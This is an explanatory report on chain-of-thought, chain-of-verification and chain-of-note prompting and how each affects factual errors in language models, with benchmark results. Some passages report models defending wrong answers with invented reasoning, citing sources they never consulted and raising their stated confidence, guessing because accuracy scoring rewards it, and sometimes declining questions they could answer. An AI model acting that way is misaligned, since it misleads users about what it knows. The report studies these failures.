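# Chain-of-thought, chain-of-verification and chain-of-note prompting as baselines for reducing factual errors in language models

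## Factual errors, the three prompting schemes and how accuracy is measured

Chain-of-thought, chain-of-verification and chain-of-note are ways of prompting a large language model to write intermediate text before its final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting (CoT), the model writes out reasoning steps. In chain-of-verification (CoVe), it drafts an answer, writes questions that check the draft, answers them and revises. In chain-of-note (CoN), it receives documents from a search system and writes a short note on each one's relevance before it answers. Researchers who propose a new way to reduce factual errors often use one or more of these schemes as baselines, meaning simpler or established methods that the new one has to improve on. A factual error is a statement in a model's output that contradicts established facts. Many papers call this a "factual hallucination", or just a hallucination.

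### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model continues a given text, called the prompt. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a model may receive DEEPSEEK, for instance, as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. This process repeats with the lengthened text until the answer is complete, and no step checks whether the text is factually correct.

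The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. With enough data, spelling mistakes disappear because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern the model could learn. A model that never saw the date in training has still learned what an answer to a birthday question looks like, so it produces one.

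Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, give an example. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, to be given only if known, and in three attempts got three different wrong dates. They also turn the intuition into a theorem. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and imagine a classifier that has to tell them apart, tested on an even mix of genuine training texts and random errors. Any language model doubles as such a classifier: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of errors in what the model generates then obeys

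error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training data assign to texts above that threshold. Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No classifier does much better than chance on dates absent from the training data, so the misclassification rate is near one half and the error rate is high. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. In a stylised version of the problem, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

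The theorem concerns models that have only been pretrained. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no factual errors (its δ would be large), and later training can teach a model to reply that way some of the time. This is called abstention, and scoring is a major reason models abstain less than they could.

### Missing knowledge and failed recall

A model can get a question wrong even when it holds the correct answer in its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases from those in which the model does not hold the answer. Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights without looking anything up.

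In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common each failure is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in more than half of its gradable attempts when given the original passage, cut off just before the fact. They count it as known only if the model clears the same bar on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two of these questions run in the reverse direction, for example asking who played their first gig at a club rather than where a band played its first gig. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they wrote no reasoning before answering. Requiring success on all four questions is strict, and developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the figures are a better guide to the balance between the two failures than to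 the error rate a user would meet.

Recall seems to go wrong very early in the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The cue leaks information, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model knew the fact, but the model could also correct most of these errors by sampling its own reasoning. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that, across three models, a scoring method using the models' internals measured more knowledge than any method using their outputs, by a relative average of 40%.

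A model can also recall the relevant facts separately but fail to combine them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which each item asks the model to choose between two candidates, and two further questions check whether it knows the facts that determine the right choice. One Claude configuration answered both further questions correctly on 76% of items but still chose the wrong candidate on 19% of those items. These wrong choices made up about 61% of all its errors.

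*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats knowledge as accessible if some rewording of the question elicits the right answer, but acknowledges that an outside observer cannot tell whether a missing fact is stored but unreachable or was never learned. The definition is still enough for judging prompting schemes. All three schemes change the text that precedes the answer, and if rewording the question can elicit the right answer, other changes to that text might too. If the model never learned a fact, it has to come from a source other than the weights.

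### The schemes side by side

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question, and a few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples for the model to imitate. In a closed-book test, the model gets no documents and must answer from parametric knowledge alone. In a retrieval-augmented test, a search system adds the documents it ranks highest for the question, often from Wikipedia, to the prompt.

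Chain-of-thought is the oldest of the three schemes and the simplest to implement, since adding "Let's think step by step" to a zero-shot prompt is enough. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced chain-of-verification and tested it closed-book. *Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced chain-of-note prompting for retrieval-augmented models. Both papers used chain-of-thought as a baseline.

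| Scheme | What goes in | What the model writes before the final answer | Model calls per question | Documents needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | The question, plus an instruction to reason or a few worked examples | Reasoning steps | 1 | No |
| Chain-of-verification | The question; later prompts carry the draft, the checking questions or their answers | A draft, questions that check it, and answers to those questions | 3 with joint verification; 3 + *n* with factored verification of *n* questions | No |
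| Chain-of-note | The question and the retrieved documents | A note on each document | 1, after a search | Yes |

Chain-of-verification uses one call to draft an answer, one to plan the checking questions and one to revise the draft. In joint verification, the planning call also answers the questions, with the draft in view. Factored verification answers each question in a separate call that doesn't show the draft, so five questions bring the total to eight calls. Another variant adds one call per question to compare its answer with the draft, for a total of thirteen. The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, since a single chain-of-note call may produce several notes and take far longer than a plain answer.

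The last column matters most for distinguishing missing knowledge from failed recall. When run closed-book, chain-of-thought and chain-of-verification can use only knowledge already stored in the model's weights. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own capabilities limit the gains from chain-of-verification. Chain-of-note can use a fact the model never learned if the search finds it.

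### ChatGPT and Vicuna

Dhuliawala and colleagues ran chain-of-verification on Meta's Llama 65B, and Yu and colleagues ran chain-of-note on the later Llama 2 7B and on OpenAI's GPT-4. Early work on factual errors also tested ChatGPT and Vicuna. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 (HISTORY.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). Its first version was a GPT-3.5 model trained further on human-written conversations and human rankings of replies. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers. It also described a form of failed recall, in which ChatGPT might claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question slightly.

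Vicuna followed on March 30, 2023. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group from several universities, fine-tuned (further trained) one of Meta's first Llama models on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training the version with 13 billion parameters cost around $300. The team claimed that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's grading of answers to 80 questions. The grades covered helpfulness and detail as well as accuracy, and the team itself called the evaluation non-scientific. The team also cautioned that Vicuna's outputs might not be factually accurate.

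ChatGPT became a standard test model because it was the system people were using, and Vicuna because its weights were public. Researchers could run Vicuna on their own machines, read its token probabilities and modify it, none of which ChatGPT allowed. Both are now far behind current models, and neither is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering without being prompted to. A 2023 result on either model therefore shows what a scheme added to a much weaker model that would otherwise have answered almost immediately.

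### The scores

Accuracy is the number of questions a model answers correctly divided by the number asked. Exact match, the strictest common rule for judging correctness, requires the whole answer to equal one of the accepted answers, ignoring small differences such as capital letters and punctuation. If the accepted answer is "Johannes Gutenberg", the reply "It was Johannes Gutenberg" fails. Because GPT-4 had not been trained to answer in the benchmarks' short style, Yu and colleagues counted its reply as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere inside it. This looser rule would also pass a reply that mentions Gutenberg only to rule him out. Recent studies, including those by Calderon and colleagues and Sok and colleagues, use another language model to grade the answers.

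Accuracy is too coarse a measure for questions with several right answers. Precision is the share of the model's listed answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the model lists. If there are four right answers and the model gives five answers, three of them correct, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here, and it is low whenever either one is low. Question-answering papers also compute F1 over the words of a single answer. If the correct answer is "Johannes Gutenberg", the reply "Gutenberg" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67, while its exact-match score is 0.

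A biography or an essay mixes dozens of true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed breaking such a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checking every one against a chosen reference source. For a text *y* with a set of atomic facts A,

f(*y*) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / (number of facts in A)

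and a model's FActScore is the average of f over all the prompts to which it responds. In the original tests the prompts asked for biographies and the source was Wikipedia.

FActScore measures precision and ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. It also leaves out abstentions. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023 while declining 14.2% of the biographies; counting those as zero would have lowered its score to 50.0%. An unsupported claim is also not always a factual error. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from the search-based system PerplexityAI and found that 43% were directly contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. Others were matters of opinion, or claims that Wikipedia did not mention but probably would have if they were true, and a tenth were annotators' mistakes.

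The rejection rate is the share of questions a model declines to answer. Yu and colleagues measure it on questions about events after the model's training, where declining is often right. On ordinary questions, a high rejection rate may mean the model is declining questions it would get wrong or ones it could answer correctly, and the other scores are needed to tell which.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

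Suppose two models with the same knowledge are each asked the same 100 questions. The first always answers and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The second abstains on the 20 questions where it is least sure. It would have got 5 of those right and 15 wrong if it had guessed, so it ends with 55 right, 25 wrong and 20 abstentions. Its accuracy is lower, 55% against 60%, but it makes 15 fewer factual errors, and 69% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 60% for the first model.

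Ranking models by accuracy rewards guessing over abstaining. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention scores zero and a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade this way. OpenAI's article reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks slightly higher by accuracy, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

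Penalizing errors changes the ranking. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 1/2, the penalty is 1 point and the two models in the example score 20 and 30. At t = 3/4, the penalty is 3 points and they score −60 and −20, so a model that declined every question would beat both. The right penalty depends on how much an error harms the user, so no single benchmark penalty can suit everyone. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt so that a model can adjust how readily it abstains.

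The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it may not explain why today's models guess, because that explanation assumes developers select their models by these scores. Developers facing the same leaderboards have produced models that behave differently. In *Jais 3* (2026), the developers of the Arabic-centred models of that name report that their models mostly abstain on factual questions they cannot answer correctly, while two of the three frontier models they tested almost always guess.

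Abstaining can also lose correct answers, as it did with five in the example. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but Llama abstained more and was wrong on 30%, compared with 59% for Gemma. However, three other models declined about half the questions or more, which limits their usefulness. OpenAI also found that training the first ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer.

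Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple method for reducing factual errors on four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell. Chain-of-note and chain-of-verification can be penalized in the same way when accuracy is the only score, because chain-of-note lets the model reply "unknown" and chain-of-verification can remove doubtful items from a draft.

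## What chain-of-thought prompting asks for and how it changes an answer

Chain-of-thought prompting has a few-shot form and a zero-shot form. Researchers published both in 2022 and tested them mainly on arithmetic, logic and commonsense questions. Both were later used to reduce factual errors.

### The two prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the few-shot form in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few sentences of reasoning before the answer in each worked example, and wrote eight such examples for arithmetic. In an example for another task, the question is whether a pear would sink in water, which is close to a question of fact. The written answer gives the density of a pear as about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than that of water, concludes that the pear would float, and ends with "So the answer is no". After a few examples like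 this, a model tends to answer a new question in the same way, and the fixed ending lets a program find the answer.

The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than with ordinary prompting. That limit applied to the models of 2022, and some models with 8 billion parameters now benefit.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) removed the examples from the prompt. Its method calls the model twice. The first prompt contains the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the model's reasoning, then adds the start of a sentence for the model to finish. For arithmetic this is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and for multiple choice it is "Therefore, among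 A through E, the answer is". A program then takes the first part of the completion that fits the expected format, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375.

With a GPT-3 model that predates ChatGPT, adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. "Let's think" reached 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, about the same as no added sentence. The second prompt, which extracts the final answer, can matter just as much. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each depend on several facts, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues ended both the direct and chain-of-thought prompts with "The answer is", direct prompting scored 54.3% and chain-of-thought 52.3%. Almost all of the apparent gain therefore came from how they extracted the answer.

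Chat models usually finish by stating an answer, so many later studies append the sentence to the question and make a single call.

### Written steps as input

The written steps become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. If *x* is the question, *z* the written steps and *a* an answer, the model gives that answer with probability P(*a* | *x*, *z*) once the steps are in place. Averaged over every chain the prompt might produce, the probability of the answer is

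P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *z*), summed over all chains *z*

A single run follows only one of these chains, so a correct answer can depend on which chain the model happens to write.

The reasoning has to come before the answer. When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in their examples to after the answer, the model still wrote out the steps after answering, but its performance on grade-school maths problems was about the same as with ordinary prompting.

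Writing more tokens also gives the model more computation, because it runs through all its layers once for every token. Wei and colleagues tested whether this alone explained the gains by having the model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, and found no benefit. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit in *Thinking to Recall*, where they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected subset of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% with the filler. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length itself contributed. On this test the benefit faded beyond roughly 2,000 tokens, and filler never matched the benefit of real reasoning. The difference from the 2022 result may be due to training, since models trained to reason could have learned to use the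 extra computation.

### Splitting a question into single facts

To answer the question "In what year was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" immediately, a model has to identify Mary Shelley and recall that she was born in 1797 before it writes anything. With chain-of-thought prompting, it can write her name first, and the name is then part of the input when it recalls the year.

The compositionality gap is the share of questions on which a model knows both of the facts it needs but fails to combine them. Earlier researchers found this gap in GPT-3, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed that it persists in newer models, using tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

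Splitting the question can introduce errors, because every step has to be right. Suppose a model recalls each of the two facts correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. It then gets both right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so chain-of-thought reduces errors only if direct answering succeeds less than 64% of the time. If direct answering succeeds 70% of the time, for example, chain-of-thought produces 6 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

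If the training text often mentions the author's birth year alongside the book, the model may have learned the combination as a single fact and do better by answering directly. If it still has to recall both facts and fails to combine them a fifth of the time, direct answering succeeds only 0.64 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. Accuracy also falls as chains get longer. At 80% per fact, a chain of three facts succeeds 51% of the time and a chain of five 33%.

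The assumption of independence is also a simplification, because a model that knows little about an obscure author may well miss both facts. The chain would succeed 80% of the time if the two failures always coincided, and 60% if they never did. On a yes/no question, a failed chain can also end in the right answer by luck. If half of the 36 failed chains did, measured accuracy would be 82%, even though only 64 of the chains were sound.

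### Recalling related facts first

Chain-of-thought can also help with a question that needs only one fact. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave a wrong name with reasoning switched off, but when reasoning was on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra.

They tested whether such facts were themselves useful by extracting them from the model's reasoning, removing any statement that gave away the answer, and putting the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model now named Birendra. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. The extracted facts also worked much better than meaningless text across two sets of factual questions, so extra computation alone did not explain the improvement.

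*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that the right reasoning for recalling a fact is whatever leads the model to produce it, and that this reasoning doesn't have to be deductive or even make sense to a person. In the arithmetic that Wei and colleagues had in mind, by contrast, each step follows from the last.

### Committing to an answer too early

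A model usually begins its reply to a yes/no question with "Yes" or "No". If that first word is wrong, the explanation that follows has to support a wrong answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting false claims snowballed hallucinations if the model can identify them as false in a separate conversation.

They wrote three sets of 500 questions and put them to ChatGPT and GPT-4:

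- **Primes:** is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The answer is always yes.
- **Senators:** did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The answer is always no.
- **Flights:** given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, is there a route from one city to another? The answer is always no.

ChatGPT's first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.40% of replies, and GPT-4's in 95.67%. Both models were often wrong, and they always justified their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about the false claim from each explanation in a new session. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%.

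All the questions in a set have the same correct answer, so a bias toward "yes" or "no" could distort these percentages. On the primes, a model that favoured "no" would deny that the number is prime and then deny that 13 divides it, which would look like recognising a mistake. This bias cannot explain the results on the other two sets, where the original error was a "yes" and the recognition a "no". On those sets, ChatGPT recognised 97% of its invented flights and around two thirds of its false claims about senators as wrong.

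Adding "Let's think step by step" delayed the answer and removed most of the errors.

| Questions | ChatGPT errors, direct | ChatGPT errors, step by step | GPT-4 errors, direct | GPT-4 errors, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |

Zhang and colleagues chose problems that they expected a model to be unable to solve in a single step, so large gains are unsurprising. Testing whether a number is prime takes a series of calculations, and finding a route means following one flight after another. Only the senator questions depend on recalled facts about the world. The improvement on those questions is striking, but a model that had only become more likely to answer "no" would also have scored perfectly. The experiment shows that committing to an answer early can lead a model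 to make false claims it would otherwise reject. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens with ordinary factual questions, many of which cannot be answered with a yes or no.

### How written steps add errors

Step-by-step prompting removed the early "Yes" or "No", but the models could still commit themselves to a mistake in the middle of the chain, because each step becomes input for the steps after it. In one attempt at the flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, and then used the invented one in its route. Of the 141 errors that ChatGPT still made with step-by-step prompting, 123 contained a claim it could separately recognise as false. GPT-4 could do the same for 55 of its 58 errors.

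Newer models show a similar pattern. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 chains per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a search-enabled model to check the facts in them. On the SimpleQA subset, 41.4% of chains containing only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. On a set of simpler questions about people, places and works, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

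Much of this gap could arise because hard questions produce both false steps and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared chains for the same question, and found a smaller gap. When they plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them, the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. This comparison still does not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because poor recall in a single attempt may produce both.

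*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes reasoning models that state something false in the middle of a chain, even though they hold the correct fact, because the preceding text misleads them. Long answers that are not chains of thought show the same tendency. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that a false claim made the next claim 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false in Qwen3 models. The ratio was higher in the larger models, but they made fewer false claims overall.

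A chain can also go wrong by continuing for too long. Kojima and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes reached the right answer to an arithmetic problem, then wrote unnecessary steps and changed its answer to a wrong one.

A second limit is that a closed-book chain brings in no new information, even when random sampling varies its steps. Calderon and colleagues found that prompted or built-in reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. Less often, it produced facts that the model did not appear to have encoded. The model may have inferred these from other facts, made an educated guess, or held them in a form the test missed. If none of these is possible, more steps only give the model more room to write something plausible.

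Finally, a longer text contains more claims. If a chain contains ten factual claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, an average of 0.5 will be false. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A benchmark that grades only the final answer doesn't count these errors, but a person who reads the steps may believe them. Later claims may also be less reliable than the first. In Chakrabarti's tests of long answers, the largest Qwen3 model's error rate on one benchmark rose from about 11% at the start of its answers to about 28% at the end.

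None of this establishes that chain-of-thought makes models less factual overall. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources and found no study in which a specific change improved a model's reasoning but reduced its factual reliability under otherwise matched conditions. Whether the benefits outweigh the added errors depends on the model and the questions, and can be tested by measuring accuracy on knowledge benchmarks.

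### Errors that become harder to detect

Written reasoning can interfere with several signals that detectors use to flag wrong answers automatically. These are the probability the model assigned to its own words, its internal activity, its stated confidence, and whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested eight hallucination detectors that use no outside source. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they compared direct answers with answers to three prompts that ask for intermediate steps, including the ordinary step-by-step instruction.

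The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. In a preliminary test on a set of multiple-choice science questions, reasoning raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% but made its errors harder to detect. The AUROC of a detector based on the probability of the chosen option fell from 86.0% to 77.4%.

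A likely explanation is that the chain has already determined the answer. Once the model has written several sentences in favour of option B, it gives "B" a very high probability whether or not those sentences are true. The probability then mostly reflects how well the answer fits the chain rather than the facts.

Cheng and colleagues then tested all 768 combinations of the four models, three prompts, eight detectors, four datasets and two ways of judging correctness. AUROC fell in 440 of them, or 57%, which is modestly more than the roughly half expected if the prompts had no systematic effect. Many of the combinations also reuse the same answers, so they are not independent tests.

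The size of the change varied greatly. With the smaller Llama model and the step-by-step instruction, the detector based on the model's stated confidence fell from 76.8% to 65.1% on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, a detector based on the probability of the model's words fell from 75.6% to 69.9%. For Mistral on another dataset, however, the AUROC of the stated-confidence detector rose from 63.4% to 75.9%. Detectors that compare several sampled answers were generally less affected. One of them, EigenScore, lost accuracy in 48 of its 96 settings.

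One of their examples shows how reasoning can mislead a detector. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model gave a wrong answer and cited sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia without looking anything up. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling produced the right film, *The Kentuckian*, in only 3 of 15 attempts with one detector and 1 of 20 with another.

The decline may be partly because reasoning corrects the easier mistakes and leaves the detector with the difficult ones. If so, the AUROC figures with and without reasoning are based on different sets of errors. The Llama model's error rate on the science questions also fell from 9.5% to 2.3% of answers. A user who reads the answers without a detector would still be better off, but a system that uses a detector to decide which answers to show needs new tests after adding chain-of-thought.

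### Why a plausible chain does not make an answer true

A model writes true and false steps by the same process, so a false step can sound as natural as a true one. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that there is "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths".

A plausible chain of thought is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the model produces plausible chains more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and produces a plausible chain for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A plausible chain then raises the probability that an answer is right from 60% to only about 61%.

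A chain of thought can reach a wrong answer without containing an obviously false statement. Kojima and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Their model reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it answered "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the same model chose when it answered directly. On that set of commonsense questions, step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

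A model may also not get its answer from the steps it writes. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it. The reasoning only restated the question and planned a search, without adding any useful facts. The model also answered correctly when the reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to a similar length. Zhang and colleagues also saw models reach correct answers through invalid steps.

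A chain helps a reader more when the reader can check it. Anyone with a calculator can see that 13 × 745 is not 9677, but errors in a biography can be harder to spot. When GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it added the dates of his terms and said that he had studied at Bowdoin College before Pennsylvania's law school. Nothing in that account shows which part is false. The error came to light only when GPT-4 was questioned in a separate session, where it gave his college as Bowdoin and rejected Pennsylvania. Chain-of-verification builds on this idea by using separate questions to check a model's claims.

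## Chain-of-thought on knowledge questions: ChatGPT, Vicuna and later models

*Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven language models on Pinocchio, a benchmark of 20,713 factual questions. Chain-of-thought barely changed ChatGPT's accuracy. For the smaller of two Vicuna models, it raised accuracy by 1 point with one kind of prompt and by 13 points with another. Other tests from the same period also gave conflicting results on whether written reasoning makes a model more factual. Much of the conflict comes from other factors that changed along with the reasoning or varied between tests, such as the wording of the control prompt, the mix of correct answers and the scoring method.

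### The Pinocchio benchmark

The answer to every Pinocchio question is "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure Enough". Hu and colleagues took claims from existing fact-checking datasets and paid ten students to rewrite them as questions. The questions fall into seven tasks, which cover claims that combine several facts from Wikipedia, claims that depend on tables, claims edited to mislead a model, facts that changed over time, claims that spread online and that journalists then checked, claims about health and science, and claims in 27 languages. Two of the researchers checked the labels of 210 questions and judged 92.4% of them correct, so even a model that knew every fact would probably lose some points.

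Each model answered under four conditions:

- **Zero-shot:** an instruction to give one of the three answers and "provide supporting evidence".
- **Zero-shot CoT:** the same prompt with "Let's think step by step" added.
- **Few-shot:** an instruction to give one of the three answers, with no request for evidence, and three example questions with bare answers.
- **Few-shot CoT:** the request for evidence again, and three examples that explain each answer before giving it. One identifies Mogadishu as a city in Somalia, then as the country's capital, and concludes "Yes".

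The table gives accuracy followed by macro F1, both in percent. For macro F1, Hu and colleagues computed F1 separately for each of the three answers and averaged the results. GPT-3.5-Turbo is the ChatGPT model that developers could call from their own programs.

| Prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 46.9 / 44.3 | 42.6 / 35.6 | 33.2 / 33.6 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 46.8 / 44.4 | 44.0 / 36.9 | 34.2 / 32.9 |
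| Few-shot | 47.2 / 44.7 | 47.0 / 38.6 | 35.5 / 34.8 |
| Few-shot CoT | 47.1 / 45.7 | 47.0 / 42.5 | 48.5 / 40.6 |

These accuracies are low. The right answer is "No" for 8,578 of the questions, so a program that always replied "No" would score 41.4%. ChatGPT scores higher than that in every condition, but by less than 6 points, and Vicuna-7B scores lower in three of the four. F1 distinguishes the models from such a program more clearly. The program's F1 would be 59% for "No" and zero for the other two answers, an average of about 20%.

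With this many questions, sampling error could move an accuracy figure by about 0.7 points in either direction, so ChatGPT's two differences of 0.1 points are indistinguishable from zero. The zero-shot comparison was also not a strong test of reasoning, because the prompt without chain-of-thought already included a request for evidence. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT's reply to that prompt opens with "No", explains that Google Search works from keywords and does not search for hypotheses, and ends by saying the answer is "yes". Hu and colleagues describe this reply as correct. Because the model was already writing an explanation before its final verdict, adding "Let's think step by step" could change little.

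The few-shot comparison is closer to what a reader would expect, because it compares bare answers with explained ones. But the two prompts also use different example questions. Vicuna-7B's 13-point gain could come from the reasoning, the particular examples or the renewed request for evidence.

### What the Pinocchio averages hide

Hu and colleagues report that chain-of-thought improved models trained to follow instructions by an average of 2.1%. Nearly all of that came from two results with few-shot prompts, in which Vicuna-7B gained 13.0 points and Google's Flan-T5 gained 12.5. The average gain in the other 14 comparisons for the eight instruction-trained models was 0.1 points.

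Vicuna-7B's results by task suggest that the format of its replies strongly affected its scores. With zero-shot prompts, chain-of-thought raised its accuracy on the table-based questions from 19.4% to 45.7% and lowered it on the deliberately misleading ones from 50.8% to 4.4%. The right answer to a misleading question is always "Yes" or "No", so random guessing between the two would score about 50%. To score 4.4%, the model must have replied "Not Sure Enough" to most of them or given no usable answer. The overall gain of 1 point combines large gains and losses, so it is a poor measure of Vicuna's knowledge.

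Models without instruction training had even more trouble giving an answer. The score of BLOOM-7B, an open multilingual model, fell from 29.7% to 6.6% with few-shot chain-of-thought. Hu and colleagues read the replies of such models and found long discussions of related matters instead of a verdict.

ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B had fewer problems of this kind, but their unchanged few-shot averages also combine gains and losses.

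| Task | ChatGPT, few-shot | ChatGPT, few-shot CoT | Vicuna-13B, few-shot | Vicuna-13B, few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several facts | 52.1% | 53.6% | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Tables | 42.5% | 44.8% | 48.9% | 48.1% |
| Misleading edits | 61.2% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 58.9% |
| Facts that changed | 43.7% | 37.4% | 53.4% | 45.4% |
| Claims spread online | 48.9% | 50.4% | 39.7% | 47.7% |
| Health and science | 42.0% | 38.7% | 47.4% | 43.5% |
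| Other languages | 42.8% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 37.8% |

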